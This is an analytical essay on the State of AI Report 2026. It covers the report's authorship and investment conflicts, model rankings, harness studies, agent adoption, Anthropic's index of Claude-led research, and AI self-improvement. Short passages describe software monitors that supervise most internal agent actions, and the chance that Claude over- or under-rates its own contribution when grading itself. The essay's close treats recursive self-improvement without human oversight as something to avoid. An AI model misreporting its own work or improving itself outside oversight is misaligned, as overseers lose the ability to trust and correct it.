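# The State of AI Report 2026 by Air Street Capital

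## What the report is, who writes it and how to read it

The State of AI Report is a free yearly slide deck that surveys artificial intelligence. Nathan Benaich writes it, and his venture capital firm, Air Street Capital, publishes it. Each edition covers the past year's research, business, politics and safety, and ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which Benaich publicly grades a year later. The ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026, according to the index of editions on Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* website. It has 244 slides and nine predictions. The last prediction is "AGI 2027", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.

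Air Street calls the report the most widely read and trusted of its kind. State of AI Report's *About the State of AI* supports this claim with a list of mentions in The Economist, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and elsewhere. The list is good evidence that journalists use the report, but weaker evidence of how many people read it. A Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy a chart from the deck if they credit it, so many readers will see the report's charts in other people's articles, possibly without the warnings that accompanied them in the original.

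### Nine editions

Benaich and Ian Hogarth, both AI investors, released the first edition in June 2018. Air Street was founded in 2019, according to Tech.eu's *Nathan Benaich's Air Street raises $232M Fund III* (2026). Hogarth co-wrote the report until 2022. *State of AI Report*, a reference page by Benaich from July 2026, lists him as the sole author since 2023.

Benaich is responsible for the report as its "sole author", but he does not do all the work. The *State of AI Report 2024* lists Alex Chalmers, then Air Street's platform lead, under "About the authors". The opening slides of the 2025 deck, which a Chinese website reposted as *2025年人工智能现状报告* (2025), credit three people besides Benaich: a graduate student in computing, a founder of a project that tracks the AI industry, and a technology policy fellow at Stanford.

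| Edition | Release | Named authors | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29 June | Benaich and Hogarth | 156 |
| 2019 | 28 June | Benaich and Hogarth | 136 |
| 2020 | 1 October | Benaich and Hogarth | 177 |
| 2021 | 12 October | Benaich and Hogarth | 188 |
| 2022 | 11 October | Benaich and Hogarth | 114 |
| 2023 | 12 October | Benaich | 163 |
| 2024 | 10 October | Benaich | 213 |
| 2025 | 9 October | Benaich | 313 |
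| 2026 | 8 October | Benaich | 244 |

The report's contents have changed with the field. The early editions had a section on talent, which covered where AI researchers train and work. Safety first got its own section in 2022, according to the report's web pages on that year. The 2025 edition added a survey of about 1,200 people who work with AI, but the web version of the 2026 edition has no survey topic.

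### The deck, the essay and the web version

The 2026 edition exists in three forms, and it matters which one a quotation comes from. The slide deck is the full text. In the launch essay, *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) comments in the first person on the developments he finds most important, including which models he found good or disappointing. The web version regroups the slides under nine topics: AI progress, agents, computing and infrastructure, business, robotics, science, policy and geopolitics, safety and security, and predictions.

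PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a detailed walk-through on a Korean developers' forum, describes each topic page as opening with a short essay, followed by findings, downloadable tables of evidence, common questions, and a list of sources with the dates on which Air Street checked them. Its writer was most struck by how often the web pages state what a number does *not* measure. For instance, the power that a data center company has contracted for the future cannot be added to the power it is using now, a partial score on a task is not the share of tasks completed, and a government's pledge is not yet spending. If a chart is shared without these caveats, it can make AI look bigger or more capable than the evidence allows.

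PyTorchKR noticed that some chart images in the web version are older than the final PDF, including one that gives the stage of a drug trial. Where the two versions disagree, the PDF is the more recent one.

### Some terms

A *model* is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a camera image, into an output, such as an answer or a steering command. The output depends on the input and on a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*. In *training*, a computer sets the weights by running the model on one example after another, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The first and broadest stage, pre-training, uses a large body of text, images or other data, and later stages fit the model to particular kinds of work. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access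 to the model, while others release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone may download. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model, given enough computing power, and the developer can no longer switch it off.

*Inference* is running a trained model to get answers or actions. A company pays for most of the training before it has a customer, then pays for inference every time somebody uses the model.

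Benaich's 2025 deck defines an *agent* as an AI system "that can take actions in an environment". The model receives a goal and chooses a step, such as opening a web page or running a command. Software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next one. This repeats until the model judges the work finished or runs out of time. The software around the model, which gives it tools, context and feedback, is called the *harness*. Because every step calls the model again, a request to an agent can require far more inference than a single question to a chatbot.

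A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to compare models. Once the leading models all score close to the maximum, it can no longer separate them, and someone has to build a harder one. *Frontier models* are the most capable models at a given time.

### How Benaich and his team put it together

Most of the deck consists of other people's findings. Benaich described the 2025 edition as a "curated compilation" of the year's most significant and thought-provoking work, and in the 2026 essay he writes that much of the effort goes into deciding what deserves attention and checking what the evidence supports. He gives no rule for what to include. This is a reasonable way to make a survey people want to read, but striking results are a poor guide to ordinary ones. If the deck shows a robot that learned a task from a video, readers can fairly conclude that some robot did so,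 but the deck will probably not show how often robots fail at such tasks.

An assistant does some of the checking. The job advertisement, State of AI Report's *Research Assistant* (2026), offered up to $3,000 for about 30 days of remote work between July and September. The assistant was to read papers and policy documents, make charts and slides, help shape the story of the year, fact-check "key content" and coordinate the outside reviewers. There may have been more than one assistant, since Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026), the firm's April newsletter, advertised for research analysts in the plural. Even so, this is not much time for 244 slides, so it seems safest to assume that the team checked most figures against their source documents and did not retest the underlying measurements.

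Less is known about the reviewers. In *The State of AI 2025* (2025), a blog's copy of the previous launch essay, Benaich thanked reviewers from large technology companies, universities, policy groups and startups, and the 2026 essay again thanks people for "peer review". At a scientific journal, an editor with no stake in a paper can refuse to print it. Benaich is both author and editor of this report, and his own firm publishes it, so the reviewers can advise him, but it is hard to see how they could stop him from publishing.

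The figures vary widely in quality, which matters more than any copying error. Some come from independent sources. Gallup polled Americans about data centers, and the research group Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of using models has fallen. Others come from companies describing themselves. The AI company Anthropic supplied the figure for how much of its own model research its model Claude leads, and the robotics company Skild scored its robot on its own measure. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on the predictions, Lee (2026) objects that two of the most prominent numbers in the essay, the revenue of the leading AI companies and the Anthropic figure, are self-reported. Such data can be accurate, but the company chose what to count and when to publish, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the count.

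Benaich writes that he made revisions "right up to the last minute", so the deck's facts run to early October 2026, though many are older. The Gallup poll dates from March, some of the business data from the second quarter, and Anthropic's research figure from August. The essay flags a few of the points most likely to go out of date, such as Google's lead "for now" in one ranking of models and the still undecided effect of local opposition to data centers on the November elections. Other statements can go out of date just as fast but aren't flagged.

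### The investor and the claim to independence

Air Street invests in what it calls AI-first companies in Europe and North America. In March 2026 it raised its third fund of $232 million. Tech.eu describes it as Europe's largest investment firm with a single partner, so Benaich alone decides what to invest in. The firm puts $500,000 to $15 million into young companies and up to $25 million into some older ones. The money comes from American university endowments, foundations, hospitals and institutional investment platforms, according to the firm's announcement on Air Street Press.

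Benaich does not hide this. In the essay's passage on robotics he names four of his investments, and in the passage on science he names a fifth:

- Sereact, which makes robots for warehouse work
- Wayve, which develops AI drivers for cars
- Black Forest Labs, which makes models that generate images
- Odyssey, which builds world models, meaning models that predict how a scene will change in response to actions
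- Profluent, which designs proteins such as gene editors

He says he sees robotics approaching a turning point partly through these investments, and sees progress in biology "first hand" at Profluent. The essay's two examples of world models, Wayve's GAIA-4 and Odyssey-3, are both products of companies in which he has invested.

The disclosure also has gaps. The essay mentions that a drug from the biotechnology company Enveda is entering a further stage of human trials, but not that Benaich has a stake in the company. Air Street Press' *Air Street Capital*, the firm's review of 2025, lists Enveda among the investments he made with his own money or before the firm existed. The same list includes Crusoe and Lambda, which supply computing power for AI. The essay doesn't name either company, but it has a long passage on how much more computing power the world will need.

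The State of AI Report nevertheless claims to be independent, and its reference page says that no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. If so, companies can't buy a slide or use sponsorship to influence what Benaich writes about their products. But theVC firm that publishes the report can still own part of a lab, and Benaich makes money if the companies he has backed do well. Air Street says it was also the first investor in poolside, which it describes as a frontier AI company.

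GAIA-4 and Odyssey-3 may still be good examples. An investor with good judgment would own shares in the companies most worth writing about, and his access to them may teach him things an outsider would miss. A reader can't tell from the essay alone whether this explains Benaich's choices or whether he is partial to his own investments, so it helps to look for similar work by companies in which he holds no shares.

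His more general interest is harder to correct for because it isn't tied to a particular company. His fund backs only AI-first companies, so it gains when other people come to believe that such companies will win. In the essay, Benaich reports that companies built around AI have been growing faster than companies that added AI to existing software. He warns that this doesn't establish that adopting AI causes faster growth, but adds that he suspects it does. The finding comes from the firm that collected the data, and the warning is correct. His suspicion may be right too, but it should carry less weight than the finding or the warning because he has invested on the strength of it.

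Stanford University's AI Index, a similar annual survey also in its ninth edition, comes from a steering committee of academics and industry experts, according to the United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*. The committee listed in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the AI Index isn't free of interests either, but they are spread over many people rather than one, as in the State of AI Report. Despite this difference, Stanford HAI also found, like the State of AI Report, that tests meant to stay hard for years now become too easy for models within months.

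## Rankings of frontier models and the effect of better tools

Benaich's first claim about the technology is that the frontier has become a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He bases this on two public rankings with different leaders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis computes from benchmark scores, with 58 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each. Argon led Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, with a rating of 1525. PyTorchKR takes these figures from slide 5, which also lists the best Chinese open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at 46 points on the index.

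### How the two rankings work

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index by running each model on a set of benchmarks, putting the results on a common scale and taking an average with fixed weights. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version in use in late September gave about 40% of the weight to office work, such as multi-week business projects and questions about long PDFs, and another 20% to programming. The rest went to hard expert questions, physics problems, long documents and factual knowledge, including how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The most heavily weighted test, AA-Briefcase, counted for 15%, so a model that gained 20 points on it and nothing elsewhere would rise by three points overall. The total therefore doesn't show whether a five-point lead comes from a small advantage everywhere or a large one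 in a few places.

AI models grade two of the office-work tests, which together carry a quarter of the weight, by comparing pairs of submissions and picking the better one. The judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to reduce favoritism toward a judge's own model family, which should help keep the comparison fair among those three labs. It may not protect other labs if all three judges favor the same kind of submission.

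Arena works more like a chess league. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the votes determine each model's rating. On the usual chess scale, a model rated A should beat one rated B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so only the difference between two ratings matters. In March, Stanford HAI reported ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. By the formula, Anthropic would win about 53 votes in 100 against OpenAI, a lead that most people comparing the two would have trouble noticing.

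The disagreement between the two rankings is unsurprising. An Arena voter can quickly judge whether an answer is clear, pleasant and to the point, but will rarely check a long calculation. In AA-Briefcase, an agent gets up to 500 turns to produce finished files from a folder of source documents, and nobody sees how agreeable it is while it works. The index probably deserves more weight when choosing a model for long unsupervised jobs, and Arena when building a chatbot.

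### A race with changing entrants

The three-lab description was accurate on the day of publication, but had only recently become so. In January, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within two points of each other at the top of the index, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. By July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 3 September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model was in tenth place, behind a new one from Meta. Google had still not released its flagship model, which was due in June.

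Argon changed this on 30 September, eight days before the State of AI Report came out, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Google was "back as one of the top three labs". Google's place in the top three thus depended on one new model, which PyTorchKR says only selected users could access at the time.

The lead changed just as quickly. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model had tied with Anthropic's at about 40% of the cost per task. Opus 5.5 took the sole lead 13 days later.

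By November the order had changed again. Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), ranked Google's newer model third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In early December the strongest public models still came from the same three labs. Benaich's claim has therefore held up for two months so far, although every model he named in support of it has lost its place.

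Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index in November, but that score isn't directly comparable with Opus 5.5's 58 because Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests in October. GPT-6 Astra has 53 in the report but now has 57 on Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, probably because of the new tests. The website Globaia stopped using the index for its chart of progress since 2023 because the new version re-scored only the newest models. It switched to an Epoch AI index, which Fable 5.2 also leads.

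### When a benchmark reaches its ceiling

Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests because models keep improving until they can answer nearly every question. A mathematics test with 30 questions can distinguish a model that solves 12 from one that solves 20. But if both solve 29, the test can't show whether one of them could solve far harder problems, because it doesn't contain any. Any small differences between scores near the maximum are mostly due to luck and mistakes in the test itself.

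Such mistakes can put the highest achievable score below 100%. Until September, for example, Artificial Analysis gave programs in one of the index's scientific coding tests 60 seconds to run, and marked some correct but slow ones as failures. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the models.

Benaich sees benchmarks approaching their ceilings in mathematics, scientific reasoning and coding. According to slide 37, the main tests in his previous edition have all reached their ceilings or come close. The Intelligence Index shows how quickly this can happen. AIME 2025, a set of competition problems for high-school students, entered the index in August 2025 and left it in January 2026, together with a broad knowledge test and a coding test. This change of tests lowered the best score from 73 to 50, although no model had become worse. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) swapped in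 more tests, which it said would "better separate frontier models". One of these, a set of command-line tasks, lasted until September.

A full score shows that a model can do the tasks in the test. It is weaker evidence that the model has the skill the test is named after, particularly when the questions are public and may be in the training data. Benaich asks for new evaluations that show what models "can reliably do", which seems the more urgent half of his request. Most rankings report average success, and an average of 90% could mean that a model always fails on the same tenth of the tasks or that it occasionally fails on any of them. The difference matters to users who want to leave an agent to work unsupervised.

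### The same model with better tools

Better tools may make up for some of a model's weaknesses. As evidence, Benaich cites a coding study in which GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, went from solving 52.5% of 100 tasks to 65.5% with no change to its weights.

The study, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source software. The sample had roughly the same mix of difficulty as the full set. In each task, an agent has to repair the code so that a failing test passes, without breaking the tests that already passed. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses, twice each, and allowed 50 steps per attempt.

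The minimal harness gave the model long tool descriptions and raw error messages, and added each step to a growing history. The improved harness summarized old steps, brought back relevant ones when needed, explained errors in a fixed format and retried tools that had failed. The full harness also checked the work after each step, checked whether the agent was stuck in a loop, and could return to an earlier state.

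| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

In the logs, agents using the minimal harness often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of what they had learned or broke something else. The full harness seems to have helped because its checks caught many failed edits and incomplete repairs before the agent submitted them.

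Benaich chose the model with the largest gain. The other two improved by 8.5 points each.

With 100 tasks and a success rate around 60%, the margin of error is nearly ten points in either direction, if the tasks are treated as a random sample of similar work. The comparison between harnesses is more precise because both were tested on the same tasks. For example, if the full harness solved 20 tasks that the minimal one failed, and failed 7 that the minimal one solved, the 13-point gain would have a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 23 points. Repeating the runs guards against a lucky run but doesn't add any new tasks. All three models improved at every step in both runs, so the direction of the effect is believable, though the 13-point estimate is much less so.

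The sample is also too small to rank the models. Within any one harness, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart, a difference of a few tasks. Zhang and colleagues count six cases in which changing the harness reversed the order of two models, but with gaps this small, several of those reversals could be due to chance alone.

A more serious problem for Benaich's use of the study is that its baseline, the minimal harness, was deliberately bare. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), GLM-5.1 solved 72.7% of tasks from the same benchmark in an ordinary setup, a higher share than in Zhang and colleagues' best harness. The tasks and limits were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But GLM-5.1 took 55 steps on average in the ordinary setup, and Zhang and colleagues stopped it at 50. Their full harness may have mostly made up for a tight step limit and a poor baseline harness.

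In research on other harnesses, the choice of harness also made little difference. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks in several languages, GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in four established harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) repeated identical runs to measure how much results vary by chance. A newer GLM model solved 22 and 19 of 45 hard coding tasks in one harness, 20 and 18 in another, and 18 both times in a third. The results varied about as much between runs in the same harness as between different harnesses.

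Zhang and colleagues go further than Benaich and argue that, among comparable frontier models on long tasks, the harness is often more important than the model. In their experiment, the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. They don't claim that this ratio is universal, and they had picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, which limits how much the choice of model could affect the results. Wider comparisons mostly find that the model matters more. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the spread between models across many benchmarks was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. On medical tasks, *MedicalHarness* (2026) attributes 58% of the variance to the model, 12% to the harness, and another 12% to the particular combination of the two.

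The harness can matter a great deal when a model has little room for its history. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited that room to about 20,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Shortening old tool results and stepping in when the work stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared 176 settings and also found that managing the history helps most when space is short, mainly because it keeps the agent from running out.

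A harness can also make a model perform worse. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the odd memo out in 44% of cases without a harness, 100% with one harness and 10% with another.

Benaich concedes that GLM-5.1 is an older model but writes of its result that "the principle holds". I agree if the principle is that a bad setup can hide what a model can do. Someone who already uses a decent harness shouldn't expect another 13 points from a better one.

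### Agents outside software teams

Benaich thinks this matters well beyond programming. He cites OpenAI research that found its coding agent, Codex, growing fastest among non-developers. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex each week rose 137-fold among individual customers, 189-fold in organizations and 12-fold inside OpenAI, according to Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future* (2026). OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports growth among business customers since February of 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, 26-fold in marketing and 5-fold in engineering.

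Growth factors like these depend as much on the starting number as on the final one. A law department that went from one user to 108 would have grown 108-fold. Benaich mentions the "small starting points" in the chart's title, and other figures allow a rough estimate of their size. *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (Axios, 2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, and *OpenAI shift to agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) puts knowledge workers at about a fifth of them, or a million people. If these knowledge workers are roughly the same group as OpenAI's non-developers, there were only some 5,000 to 7,000 of them the previous August.

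A million weekly users is still a lot for a coding product, but that count doesn't show how much of their work they do with it. In organizations, Vaughan writes, engineers got 26.8% of their AI output tokens from Codex, and people in legal roles got 1.9%. Lawyers may be the fastest-growing group and still do nearly all their AI work in a chatbot.

OpenAI sells Codex, and its figures measure users and text, not the quality of the work. OpenAI also warns in its paper that it is not a typical workplace, because its staff know the models well, extra use costs them little and management encourages it. The data support Benaich's claim that agents are spreading to other professions. His claim that this is a "much larger opportunity" than coding is a forecast, and he invests in AI companies.

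### Is it a "human skill issue"?

Some people get far more out of AI than others, and Benaich attributes much of the gap to knowing how to set it up and use it. He calls this a "human skill issue" rather than an "AI technology issue", and wants an AI equivalent of the Genius Bar, Apple's in-store help desk, to give people hands-on help.

There is some evidence for this. The harness experiments show that the same model can succeed or fail depending on its setup, and few office workers know what a harness is. OpenAI also finds that the tenth of firms with the heaviest use generate 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January, although both can buy the same models. However, this is a difference in use, and OpenAI selected the top group by how much they used the models. Those firms may be more skilled, or they may have more work that suits an agent,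 or a larger budget.

The evidence on reliability is harder to square with his view. Agents failed about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks in Stanford HAI's 2026 survey, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*. Researchers had set up those tests, so user confusion can't explain the failures. Newer models do better, but their remaining errors are hard to predict. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models on 642 coding tasks in several harnesses. The difficulty of the task explained 31.7% of the variance in success, the model 2.65% and the harness 0.29%. Another 65% was variation from one task and run to the next. Some of that may come from particular models suiting particular tasks, which an experienced user could learn to exploit, but much of it is probably chance, which user training would not remove.

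Benaich's own experience also counts against him here. He found Opus 4.6 good, Opus 5 a step back in the spring, and Opus 5.5 good again in the fall. Those differences presumably came from the models and not from changes in his skill. He calls the models' abilities "spiky" and expects that many of today's weaknesses will be "learned away" as models and harnesses improve together. He also predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate through a month of customer work. If he is right, much of the skill he now wants people to learn will become unnecessary.

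## AI doing AI research

Benaich expects models and harnesses to improve together and to "build themselves". His main evidence comes from Anthropic. By the company's internal index, Claude led 26% of measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Benaich adds that researchers set the tasks and supervise the work, and that Anthropic reports faster development as a result. The 26% figure doesn't mean that research now goes 26% faster or that a quarter of it happens without people.

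### How Anthropic built the index

The index comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September post by Anthropic about how it makes its models. Most public tests instead measure what a finished model can do.

To list what its researchers do, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much of the work AI does. A separate Claude grader then assigned levels on an automation scale that Epoch AI had proposed. The August results below come from PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

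| Level | Who does the work | Share in August |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI alone, with no human intervention | 0% |
| AL4 | AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction, and people supervise | 26% |
| AL3 | AI and people work together | more than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | People, with some help from AI or none | less than 10% |

"Led" means AL4. For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out which of two training settings works better. Claude writes the code, starts the runs, fixes what breaks and reports the result. The researcher chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer. If they had gone back and forth over the code and results, the task would probably count as AL3.

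The index counts tasks that cross a threshold, so a modest change in Claude's contribution can make it jump. For example, if the threshold were 80% and Claude's share of a typical task rose from 70% in February to 85% in August, the task would move from "not led" to "led" although Claude's share grew by only about a fifth. With most of the work already at AL3, a small further gain in reliability could push many more tasks over the threshold. The rise from under 1% to 26% is good evidence that researchers hand over more whole tasks, but it doesn't show that Claude contributes 26 times as much.

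The source of the task list may also overstate Claude's share, because running an experiment leaves many messages and files, while an idea somebody has on the way home may leave none. Claude's share can also go up without anybody giving up any work, because people ask for more when Claude can do it. If Claude can check 50 settings overnight, a researcher will ask for 50 where they used to try three.

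Claude itself judged how much Claude does, using records that outsiders can't see. It could have overrated its own part or just as easily underrated it, and nobody outside can tell. PyTorchKR says outside verification would need, among other things, a check of the grader by a third party or with another company's model. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them about the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

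Human supervision is also looser than the phrase suggests. PyTorchKR reports that about 30,000 agents were active at the same time on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform. Software checks the agents' actions before they take them, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, according to IT之家. Other software reads finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Researchers presumably also look at the results they asked for, but software alone supervises most individual actions.

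### Why a share of the work is not a gain in speed

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 26 of those days go to tasks that Claude can now lead. If Claude does them ten times as fast as a person, they take 2.6 days. The other 74 days stay as they were, so the project takes 76.6 days and runs about 1.3 times as fast as before. Even if Claude finished its tasks instantly, the project would still take 74 days, a gain of 1.35 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

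1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The part that AI doesn't touch soon becomes the bottleneck, and making Claude faster still hardly helps.

The same arithmetic can give a much larger gain if it includes faster joint work, the index's large middle category. Suppose Claude makes the 64 days of joint work go 1.5 times as fast and the last 10 days don't change. The project then takes 2.6 + 42.7 + 10 days, or about 55, which is 1.8 times as fast. These speeds are invented, but if they are roughly right, joint work saves about as many days as the work Claude leads, and Benaich leaves that saving out of his headline number.

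The gap between output and progress is clearest in code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June. Two months later, it led 26% of research. In a discussion under a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, one commenter considers a team that spends half its time on coding and needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, the team could use at most twice as much code, because people would still have to do the other work. According to another comment there, a team can test more ideas than before and still find good ones about as often as it used to.

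Researchers disagree widely about how much faster people would have to work to speed up AI progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it saw. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, takes this to mean people working roughly 40 times as fast, and finds it far too pessimistic. It guesses that about five times would be enough, and puts the figure implied by a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around eight. Much of the disagreement is about how badly a shortage of chips would hold up researchers who could suddenly think and write code much faster. With estimates ranging from five to 40, determining how much AI speeds up research requires measuring progress itself, rather than counting tasks or lines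 of code.

### Karpathy's overnight experiments

Anthropic's research takes place behind closed doors, so Benaich also points to an example that anyone can run at home. Autoresearch is a small project by Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI. It goes through the same steps again and again:

1. An agent changes something in the code that trains a small model, such as how far each training step shifts the weights.
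2. It runs the new code for five minutes on one GPU, the kind of chip on which most AI runs.
3. It compares the result with the best one so far.
4. If the new result is better, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the earlier code and tries something else.

An agent running five-minute experiments back to back could complete 96 in eight hours, or 80 if it needs another minute each time to read the result and write the next change. A person could run the same experiments, but would have to stay awake to do it overnight.

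Some of the changes the loop keeps will have scored better only by luck. Training is partly random, so two equally good versions of the code will usually get slightly different scores. Even if none of the 96 changes had any effect, the loop would still find a "new best" about four times on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/97, which is 4.2). A careful researcher would rerun the winning changes before trusting them.

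The five-minute limit also means that the agent keeps changes that help right away and discards those that help only in a longer run or a larger model. The agent will also miss two changes that work well together if each one alone makes the score slightly worse.

Most of what people would call research happens before the loop starts or after it ends. Someone has to choose the problem, the starting code and the score, and later find out why a change helped, whether it would also help a model thousands of times larger, and whether the score was worth improving. Autoresearch does automate a useful part of the job, as Benaich says, which is the long process of trying things out.

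This isn't self-improvement, though, because the agent edits the code that trains a different model. A model that trains in five minutes on a single chip is far too small to take over the agent's job, and the agent itself doesn't improve from one night to the next. Self-improvement would require using the agent's findings to train its successor, which takes a lab with far more than one GPU.

### Can AI learn scientific taste?

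Benaich thinks agents still need what he calls scientific taste, meaning the ability to choose experiments, recognize promising directions, and know when to abandon a familiar approach. He argues that papers may be a poor way to learn it because they leave out the alternatives, the failures and the decisions along the way. A paper typically describes the method that worked, while the failed attempts stay in notebooks and chat messages. A model trained on papers therefore gets many examples of successful ideas but few of the failed ones that looked just as good at the time, which makes it hard to learn how to tell them apart.

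He aims for a shift like the one DeepMind's AlphaGo program caused in Go. In 2016, AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, partly with moves that experts at first took for mistakes.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) gives some support to his diagnosis. Nearly 6,750 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences rated ideas that AI models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers, returning about 25,000 sets of ratings. People proposed null hypotheses (that an effect doesn't exist) more freely than the models, none of which did so unless asked. Training mostly on positive results could explain this, but so could other causes, such as training that rewards models for sounding helpful.

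The same study also gives a reason to doubt his remedy. Evans trained a fairly small open-weight model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted their judgments up to 27% better than leading models. So a model seems able to learn at least one part of taste, knowing which ideas experts will like, without any record of failed work. That may not be the most valuable part, since the scientists tended to favor ideas that resembled their own and preferred likely ideas to novel ones.

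Benaich wrote of taste as something he wants to see next. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), dated three days before the State of AI Report came out, had already tested one part of it, how well models choose experiments in AI research. Each model received a fixed problem and decided which experiments to run. The same coding agent carried them out for every model, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts worked on the same eight tasks, at least two on each, and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

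Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard. It could reach the experts' score with 2.3 times less computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. Because there were only eight tasks, the range around that factor is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above one. Models' advantage in computing has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Newer models seem to reach a good answer much sooner, but their final scores are still improving at the old pace.

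TasteVal gives the model a problem, but choosing the problem may be the harder part of taste. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning et al., 2026) tested this by giving six models the scientific literature up to 2025, asking them for research proposals, and comparing more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models did about as well as the research communities at naming broad directions but much worse at proposing concrete approaches.

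The result suggests that AI is poor at predicting what researchers will do, but it is weaker evidence about whether the proposals were good. A brilliant idea that nobody had in 2026 would score no better than a foolish one, and AlphaGo's most famous moves would have failed a test of this kind. An internal Anthropic test has a similar problem. According to The Next Web, Claude agreed with the human researcher about the next step at difficult points in real research sessions 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. More agreement probably means better judgment as long as Claude is the weaker researcher, but agreement should start to fall once Claude is the stronger one.

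The AlphaGo comparison also counts partly against Benaich's argument. AlphaGo started from records of human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero used none and became stronger by playing against itself, producing millions of its own failures. AI research suits the same approach, since a loop like Karpathy's produces a full record each morning of what didn't work. AI labs also hold the messages and work logs that papers leave out, and Anthropic built its index from them. Benaich's case for collecting records of failed work is much stronger in biology, where one experiment can take weeks and the notebooks are scattered among thousands of laboratories.

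### Has AI begun to improve itself?

Benaich writes that "sustained, fully autonomous recursive improvement remains to be demonstrated". That agrees with Anthropic's index, on which no measured work was fully autonomous in August. It still seemed true on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, described recursive self-improvement without human oversight in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as something "we must avoid".

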